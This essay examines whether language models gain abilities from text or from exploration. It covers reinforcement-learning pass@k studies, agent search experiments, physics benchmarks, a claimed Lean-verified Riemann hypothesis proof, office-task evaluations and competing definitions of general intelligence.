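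In this interview, Sutton mainly objects that a language model's weights do not change while people use it. He finds it odd to credit a system with PhD-level expertise when it can no longer learn. Javed says that the two of them do not object to extensive training before a model's release, and that their disagreement with the rest of the field is about what happens afterwards. This position is easier to reconcile with Patel's view than the one Sutton took in 2025, when he rejected the idea that language models provide good prior knowledge for learning from experience. Sutton still believes that people who start from human knowledge tend to neglect learning, but he sees no reason in principle why using human knowledge should conflict with learning.

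To illustrate the kind of learning he wants, Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A language model can respond to new information in its prompt, but Javed argues that this only uses what it already learned in training.

Updating the weights after every experience can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting a whole network to fit one new example destroys much of what it had learned before. Javed says the software company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users before it updates its model, but that method would not let one person teach a model something specific. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own step size, so that most weights barely move, and regularly adding new units with random weights. Javed thinks a developer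 would have to train a new model this way from the beginning, and Oak Lab has not yet shown that the approach works at the scale of a language model.

The objection also applies only to systems with fixed weights, not to everything a network can learn from text. Patel suggests that developers might add continual learning to existing models, for example by letting a model decide when to train itself on new material, though he is unsure how well that would work. Even a model with fixed weights can try things out within a single session, such as moves in an unfamiliar game.

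### Counting attempts

Developers already train language models by trial and error, so researchers can measure what this training adds. In the usual experiment, a model trains on mathematics problems, trying each several times, and a program checks its final answers. If the model's score rises from 30% to 60%, it may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or become more reliable on those it could already solve sometimes.

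If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, then the model learned those abilities from text during pretraining, without exploration. If it adds new abilities, then exploration contributes something that predicting text did not.

To separate the two, researchers let each model try a problem many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the estimate is

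pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right. For k = 1, the fraction is 8/10, so pass@1 is 0.20. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them miss both correct ones. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

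Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. For example, a base model might have a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, and after training it might always solve seven of them and never solve the other three. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 70%, but the base model overtakes the trained one at 12 attempts per problem, and with 64 it would almost certainly solve all ten.

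### Evidence that training makes existing abilities more reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in practice. They took 7-to-32-billion-parameter base models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families and compared them with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics tests when allowed more attempts, usually tens or hundreds. On one test, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. One trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind.

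Some of the base models' late successes could be lucky guesses. Answers in the American competition AIME, one of the six tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems each model had solved. On a test of school mathematics, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but guessing does not explain most of the successes they checked.

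Yue and colleagues also report the same pattern for programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test, and for questions about images. The models in those comparisons had already received some further training before reinforcement learning. The results concern the training methods of early 2025, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might do more. They also found that a model can gain new ways of reasoning by learning to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

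Reinforcement learning might be limited to what the base model can already do because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a problem gives the model nothing to reinforce unless at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, eight attempts have less than a one in 1,000 chance of producing a correct solution. The model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems that most require new ways of reasoning. The paper argues that developers can overcome this with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

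Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then let the base model try each problem 64 times, choosing tokens at random according to its probabilities.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
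|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems the base model solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems, and its chance of success on a single attempt was almost one in four. These problems were well within its ability, so we can infer little from this result about harder ones.

Some of the improvement came from learning to mark answers properly, because the training program accepted only answers marked in a particular way. In another model of the same size, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of marking rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. After Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics.

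A prompt can sometimes improve a model's score almost as much as training does. With a few worked examples in the prompt, a base model's score on the school mathematics test rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On a harder test, the examples raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. So most of the improvement from reinforcement learning on the easier test came from abilities that a good prompt could also bring out, but most of the improvement on the harder test did not.

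### A few different choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how many of a model's choices training has to change. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter base model's single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, raised the base model's score to 18.4%, about 90% of the full improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its score to 13.2%.

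Each replacement changes everything that the base model writes afterwards, and its solutions became almost twice as long, so the small share of replacements doesn't show that training added little. Similarly, two moves chosen by a grandmaster could decide a novice's 50-move chess game, even though they are only 4% of the novice's moves.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that training does more than strengthen the base model's preferences. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's first choice at those positions, after the same opening word, its score reached only 14.7%. They also tried making the base model's more probable solutions even more probable, which helped on an easier test but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The trained model had therefore learned which continuations tend to lead to a correct answer, and the base model often preferred others.

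Combining the models also preserved more variety. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that training can make some solutions harder to reach.

Pass@k may also not measure what people normally mean by ability. Few people would say a student can solve a problem if the student gets it right once in 64 tries and cannot tell which answer is correct. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it completes the task 82% of the time. So reinforcement learning could make a model far more capable in practice without teaching it any step it had no chance of taking before.

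### Combining skills

Teaching a model to combine skills that it has only used separately would be the clearest way to add an ability. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can do this. A model that can apply two functions separately learns to apply one to the result of the other.

*Select and Improve* (2026) describes that result but reports a different one. Its problems use arithmetic in a finite number system, such as arithmetic modulo 7, where numbers start again from 0 after 6. One kind of problem is to find the value of a formula, such as 3x + 2 when x is 4. The answer is 14, which becomes 0. Another kind is to find the x that makes the formula equal a given value, such as 5, for which x is 1. A combined problem uses the result of one part in the next.

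The experiment compared two versions of a model. Both had learned from examples all the separate skills they would need, but only one had also seen examples of problems with two parts. Both then practised problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Only the version that had seen two-part examples improved at these harder problems.

The two papers disagree about whether a model needs examples of combining steps before reinforcement learning can help, which might be because their tasks differ in difficulty. A model that has never combined two steps is unlikely to get three in a row right by chance, so it may never earn a reward. Practice on easier combinations might let it start earning rewards. *Select and Improve* does not settle this, because both versions began reinforcement learning with at least three parts. If this explanation is right, whether exploration adds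 an ability depends on how far the new task is from what the model can already do.

### Learning to search

Mathematics practice does not give a model much to explore. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore studied a model that could search for information. They argue that a model limited to one search per attempt cannot answer some questions, however many attempts it makes. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first has to identify the director, then search for that person.

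The researchers began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. They call it the base model, although its developer had already trained it to follow instructions. They trained two versions of it on the same 200 practice questions. One learned to imitate expert search transcripts that the researchers had constructed from notes on where the answers were. The other ran its own searches and received a reward of 1 when its final answer was correct.

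Each version then attempted 300 new problems, 100 each of three kinds. The mathematics problems allowed no searching. The comparison questions required two facts that a model could look up in either order. In the two-step questions, such as the one about the director, the second search depended on the first. Each search returned one of ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant. Each version made 64 attempts at every problem, with up to five searches per attempt where searching was allowed.

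| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Starting model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two-step questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On two-step questions, the reinforcement-trained model solved five that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved. It scored slightly lower with a single attempt, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%, but higher with about four or more attempts. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do when a task requires it to gather information in sequence.

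The evidence for this is weak. If training had no effect and each of the six questions that changed was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. The reinforcement-trained model's score also varied by almost as much as its lead over the starting model. It solved 80 questions when Zhai and colleagues allowed two searches, 78 with three and 81 with five, although extra searches should never reduce the number it can solve. With three searches, its lead was only two questions. A copy saved 150 training steps earlier solved 78 with five searches, one more than the starting model.

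The mathematics results show how much scores can change for other reasons. Neither version practised mathematics, yet the one trained by imitation solved five more problems than the starting model. That exceeds the four-question gain that Zhai and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning.

Failing 64 times does not prove that a question is beyond a model either. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt will fail all 64 about 53% of the time. The starting model might therefore have solved some of the five new questions with more attempts. This is more likely if, as Zhai and colleagues say, training shifted the model towards strategies it already used sometimes, without adding many new ones. On all five questions, the starting model had found the first piece of information but failed to use it properly in the next search. If it already had a small chance of doing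 so, training did not expand what it could do by their definition.

The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine two-step questions that the imitation-trained model did not, while the imitation-trained model solved only one that the reinforcement-trained model did not. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Copying the expert had also made the model's searches much less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, the imitation-trained model tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 45 for the reinforcement-trained one.

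The taxi networks differed in a similar way, as training on the shortest routes left a network unable to recover from a detour. In both cases, examples of ideal behaviour taught the model little about what to do when something went wrong. A model that practises for itself makes mistakes and can learn from the attempts in which it recovers. The transcript experiment does not show that imitation is always worse, however, because its 200 transcripts followed the same pattern and lacked the variety of ordinary text.

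## Performance of current models on unfamiliar problems

The leading models of 2026 did not learn from text alone, and they usually work as agents. An agent is a model combined with a harness, a program that lets the model search the web, run code or use other tools. If an agent solves a new problem, that shows what the whole method can achieve, but any part of it could be responsible. Failures are better evidence about text, because if a model cannot do something after training on text and much else, training on text alone probably would not have taught it either.

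### Fifty physics calculations

The simplest way to rule out a memorised answer is to ask a question whose answer nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. The answers are numbers too specific to guess. The paper estimates that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer.

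Most contributors made a new problem by altering one from their own recent papers. One problem asks for the Page time of a certain kind of black hole, which is roughly when its radiation begins to carry information out. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions instead of four. To solve the new problem, a physicist would find the paper, rework its equations for four dimensions and write a program to solve them, taking care at the end points, where the equations are hard to handle. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

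Five agents attempted all 50 problems, once with web search and once without it.

| Problems solved, out of 50 | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. It failed one problem, which no other agent solved either. That problem gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, and the intended solution stretches the meaning of some terms in the question. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several more problems wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions.

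Removing web search made little difference. Astra solved three fewer problems without it, but if search had no effect and each of those three was equally likely to be solved only with search or only without it, all three would come out the same way a quarter of the time. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. One problem uses notation that a person could not understand without looking up a particular paper, and agents solved it without access to that paper.

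However, memory alone was not enough, because a formula copied from the original paper gives the wrong answer to an altered problem. Gemini and GLM made this mistake with the Page time when they could search, using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Opus used starting data from a published paper instead of the data specified in the question, but only when it could search. The strongest agent almost always adapted what it had found or remembered, which a store of answers could not do.

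The problems may not have been completely new to the models. Some of the experts had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models can adapt known physics. It contains 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that require working out what follows if a theoretical condition changes. Without tools, the five models tested solved between 31 and 43 of the 63 published-result problems, but between 8 and 32 of the 43 altered ones. Models that are similarly good at reproducing known physics can therefore differ widely when the assumptions change. Even with tools, models made conceptual errors and left out parts of arguments. A test that marks only the final number, as *TheoPhysEval* does, would miss some of these faults.

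These problems are about the physical world, but an agent can solve them without interacting with it. One requires the agent to simulate a fluid flowing over a flat plate and measure the patterns that form. The simulation works out the consequences of equations already tested by experiment, so it falls under the exception Sutton makes for mathematics. Passing this test does not show that an agent could discover the equations by observing fluids.

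### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The physics problems called for known techniques, but nobody knew which techniques would prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and it limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from the standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million.

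Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

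Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, which he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes his four-page note. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement about curves in finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that have zeros of high multiplicity, as x³ does at 0 because the factor x appears three times. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity.

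Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length grows as the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum with a million terms would need a chain of roughly a thousand. Alpöge had chosen the direction. He had been combining two ideas in a simpler setting and had found the corresponding situation in the full problem. He says that Claude then moved well ahead of him and that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

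No one can explain the whole proof yet, but checking it does not require an explanation. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

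Claude could not have copied the answer, because no accepted proof existed. It is harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to the model. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge's success came partly from skill in directing AI and partly from access to better models and more computing power, but does not know how much each contributed. Comparing the failure in August with the success in November does not help much, because the model and the computing power may have changed along with the human guidance.

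Other results depended less on expert guidance. Chandra and colleagues report that agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, in some cases when prompted by someone with no formal mathematical expertise. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers another major result, an internal OpenAI model's solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

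Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on why such problems are prized: people were fairly sure that the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A model trained on the literature of every area has an advantage in looking for connections, and the proof draws on methods from across number theory. In this case, breadth gained largely from text seems to have helped produce a proof that was not in the text.

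Mathematics also provides unusually good feedback, because Lean can check almost at once whether a step in a model's proof is valid. Few other activities have this, and Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis does not carry over far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model that could solve it might still struggle to plan a wedding.

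### Research and office work

Chandra and colleagues point out that before physicists can calculate anything, they have to construct a theory, think of a good question about it and turn the question into something that can be calculated. By October 2026, agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In the researchers' experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They are also poor at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard, whereas a good physicist finds an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues have not measured any of this and accept that other physicists may have had different experiences.

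The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects and require a model to gather context and use tools as an employee would. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November, and none did any task to the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This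 preference may help explain the other faults, because a model that overrates its first attempt is less likely to make a second.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Epoch's employees have had time on the job to learn what their colleagues want. A capable new recruit might also fall short in the first week, but would learn from corrections. A model with fixed weights starts the next task without those corrections unless someone puts them in its prompt. Sutton and Javed object to this limitation.

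Models also do badly at some research where the results are measurable, so poor judgment about quality cannot be the whole explanation. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI, and they achieved 15% and 2% of the gain from a method that people had invented. Testing a training method requires training a network with it, which takes much longer than checking a line of proof, so a model can try far fewer ideas and has to choose them more carefully.

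MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment by CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, in which agents wrote research papers that the graders rejected. CRUX had already put an app built by an agent into Apple's App Store. Its agents could evidently produce working software, so they were probably weak at deciding what to investigate or at interpreting what they found.

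### Exploring within a session

Games with unknown payoffs show what it takes to explore within a single session. Suppose a player has 20 turns to divide between two slot machines. Machine A pays an average of 50 cents a turn. Machine B either pays $1 every turn or never pays, and there is a 40% chance that it pays every turn.

For a single turn, A is the better choice, because B is worth only 40 cents on average. Over 20 turns, the player should try B once and then stay with whichever machine is better:

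always play A: 20 × $0.50 = $10.00

try B first: 0.4 × 20 × $1 + 0.6 × 19 × $0.50 = $13.70

Trying B loses the player 10 cents on average in the first turn but gains them nearly $4 over the session. A player who always picks the option that looks best for the next turn will never discover this. Remembering the result matters just as much. A player who tries B, forgets what happened and goes back to A can expect a total of $0.40 + 19 × $0.50 = $9.90, which is less than the $10 they would have expected without exploring.

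ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration with puzzle games that come without instructions. In a made-up example, the screen shows a blue square, a small yellow tile, and grey walls with a yellow gap. The player has four buttons and learns by pressing them that they move the square. The square can't pass through the gap until it touches the tile and turns yellow. The player has to work out that the gap is a door and that getting through it is the goal. Later levels might add a second colour or a limit on moves.

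Trying every button in every position would eventually solve many such games, so the test also measures efficiency. Its score, relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. If people finish a level in 20 actions and a model needs 200, the model gets little credit. A model that matched people on every level would score 100%. A model could score 40% by finishing most levels inefficiently or by finishing fewer levels efficiently.

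The result depends heavily on what the model can remember. After every action, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, the working it writes before choosing an action. As a game went on, the harness also removed the oldest actions from the prompt. MINT Research reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning and the harness condensed older material instead of deleting it. The model also wrote only about a sixth as much text.

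The model had the same weights in both cases, so the first score seriously understated what it could do. Under the official harness, it was like the player who tries machine B and forgets the outcome. It wrote less text in the second case, probably because it no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

The memory problem is partly a limitation of the model, not just a fault in the test. A person who plays a new game remembers what they tried without anyone arranging it. The model's learning within a session exists only as text that another program has to keep, and someone had to find a good way of keeping it. But people also rely on notebooks and other aids for long tasks, and nobody concludes that a scientist who uses a notebook has not learned anything.

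Even the higher score is well below the human standard, and it may overstate the model's ability because developers could train on the public games or similar ones. The result dates from July 2026, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* already ranks two newer models above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's overall index.

The score shows some ability to explore, because a system that could only repeat what worked in training would have little to guide it in a game whose rules it had to discover. This agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a network can learn how to run its own experiments from other people's. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether it learned to explore by reading about experiments or by practising in interactive settings.

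### Whether developers assemble breadth field by field

A system could perform well in many fields because it is good at learning in general, or because its developers prepared it for each field separately. Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, thinks recent progress owes a lot to separate preparation. In his account, the first wave of language models became broad by training on the public web, which covers a huge range of subjects. Once developers had used almost all of it, progress took more work. To improve a model in one area of finance or healthcare, they now find or generate data about that area, remove duplicates and poor writing, and rephrase the rest. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

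Ng's main evidence is that a typical person has seen vastly less text than a model and practised far less at using a computer, yet can adapt to a much wider range of tasks. After training on the entire public web, a model still had trouble using simple websites reliably or writing in some styles that many editors could manage. Ng suggests that people may do better because they learn continuously from feedback or have a better way of representing what they see and hear, but says much of the explanation is unknown.

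The work on *PHYRD* includes an example of the process he describes. Zhang and colleagues used the system that generates their physics problems to produce training data. Training on this data raised the accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 61% to 72% on OpenAI's FrontierScience test. Such a large gain from data about one subject suggests that the model's earlier training had left much of that subject unlearned. But FrontierScience is a separate test, so the model had learned something it could apply to questions written by others.

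Models are also stronger in some fields than in others, as one would expect if developers invest unevenly across fields. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index, a record at the time, and 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Both models are strong in both fields, and they scored 166 and 164 on the overall index. These differences are modest, and people with general intelligence also have uneven profiles.

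The physics results are difficult to explain only by separate preparation for each area. The 50 problems cover 11 areas, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. Developers may well have trained GPT-6 Astra on physics problems, but they are unlikely to have built one practice environment for black strings and another for fluid flowing over a plate. More plausibly, the model learned the specialised knowledge from the literature and learned to calculate carefully by practising on other problems. In that case, it got most of its breadth from text, and a skill it had practised in some fields worked in others.

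Such transfer may still be limited to fields that resemble one another. Most of the physics problems call for equations, code and a numerical answer, as do many of the exercises on which developers train models. Epoch's office tasks are less like those exercises, and the same family of models falls short on them. Ng's account predicts this pattern. It also predicts that models will improve at office work as developers gather examples of it, but that those examples will help less with kinds of work for which nobody has gathered any.

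People, like models, need training in each field. Physicists spend years learning their own specialty, and most would have to start again to work in another. But a model may need much more material each time. A physicist who changes fields can become useful after reading some papers and getting advice from colleagues, while a developer may have to prepare a large amount of data or a set of simulated environments to train a model. Ng thinks models can generalise to a limited extent, and he expects this ability, together with piecemeal improvements, to keep progress rapid.

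An experiment could separate the two explanations better than the performance of finished systems can. A developer could train several copies of a model, leave a different field out of each copy's specialised training, then measure how much data each copy needed to catch up in the missing field. If that amount fell steadily as the number of other fields grew, the model would be getting better at learning as well as accumulating skills. If every new field needed as much data as the last, Ng's description of a long slog would apply to the models' learning as well as to the developers' work.

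## Whether these abilities amount to general intelligence

AI systems can now help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet they fall short at Epoch AI's office work. People can accept both facts and still disagree about whether these systems are generally intelligent. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) distinguishes what intelligence is from how anyone could tell that a machine has it, and definitions of general intelligence differ on both questions.

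### Success in every kind of environment

The broadest definition covers any system that can act and receive rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared informal definitions of human intelligence and concluded that what they share is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

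Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score. The agent π is any rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment μ is a rule that determines what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

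Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. If an intelligence test gives the series 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person continues with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 20 bits. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the 20-bit environment and nothing in the others. A generalist earns 0.5 in the 3-bit environment, 0.3 in the 5-bit one and nothing in the 20-bit one.

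specialist: 2⁻²⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.000001

generalist: 2⁻³ × 0.5 + 2⁻⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 0.072

For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which rewards followed which actions and usually repeats the best action.

A language model counts as an agent here if a program writes the history into its prompt and carries out its replies. A model with fixed weights still qualifies, because the formula places no limits on how an agent works internally, and the model can adapt to what its prompt contains. The model would very probably outscore Deep Blue, but nobody can say by how much, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The formula also ranks agents without setting a minimum score for intelligence, and Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. They suggest that a human might not score very highly compared with some learning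 programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

### Learning new skills from little experience

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his objection that ordinary tests measure skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data.

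Suppose two programs both win 90% of their games at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. They are equally skilled, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, unless it had already mastered a nearly identical game.

To apply Chollet's definition to a language model, we have to decide whether pretraining counts as practice. If it does, models are very inefficient, since they need thousands of times as many words as a child. If pretraining is more like evolution, practice begins with the prompt, and a few examples are often enough for the model to do a new task. But Chollet also discounts prior knowledge, so the model gets less credit when the task resembles many in its training data.

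Models do worse on less familiar tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below the human standard on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that Chollet began. Epoch AI had agents play the card game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and take their own notes. The agents tried far fewer kinds of deck than the game offers, and newer models showed no clear tendency to try more. Even detailed advice from an experienced player helped only modestly.

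Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that developers have made models much better at learning from limited data, and thinks they have mostly widened and improved the data. Larger networks do learn more from the same text. In a post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he considers whether size alone could close the gap with people, given that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a leading model perhaps 5 trillion weights. A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to training runs in 2022 suggests that it could not:

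loss = L₀ + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀, A and B are constants. When a developer chooses N and D to minimize the loss for a fixed amount of computing, the N term is about 0.82 times the D term. An infinitely large network would remove the N term entirely, so the D term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The developer could cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. That would close very little of the data gap with children, though a different kind of network or training might not follow this formula.

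### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, compares AI systems with people directly. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum score of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
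|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The website of *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for these two models. Both are now old, so the score of 57 is a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026.

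A text-only model can score at most 80, because it gets no points for vision or hearing, and it would also lose points on the parts of working memory that involve images and sound. So no text-only model could be an AGI by this definition, however well it reasoned. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could not have scored above 80 either. The definition describes what an educated adult can typically do, and someone can fall well short of that and still be generally intelligent.

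Trouble with vision can also lower a model's score for reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a test like Raven's matrices when the puzzles were described in words instead of shown as pictures. With the descriptions, they did better than most people. In another case, the models' performance dropped sharply when an engineer enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic.

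The models score zero on storing memories because their weights are fixed, and these zeros are harder to explain away. *A Definition of AGI* treats long prompts as a workaround that hides this weakness and becomes impractical over days or weeks. It warns that a system could score 90 in total and still be badly impaired by amnesia. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix most of the other gaps but think this one needs a breakthrough. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028.

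### Breadth and depth by human standards

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that general intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth is ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth is strong performance within them. They judge how much is enough using clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which does not.

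They mainly argue that it is only fair to judge machines by the standards we apply to people. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No individual is perfect or has mastered every subject, and hardly anyone makes a revolutionary discovery, so they argue that nobody should require these things of a machine. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use, from lowest to highest: passing the Turing test, performing at an expert level in several fields, and making revolutionary discoveries. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two. In one Turing test, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

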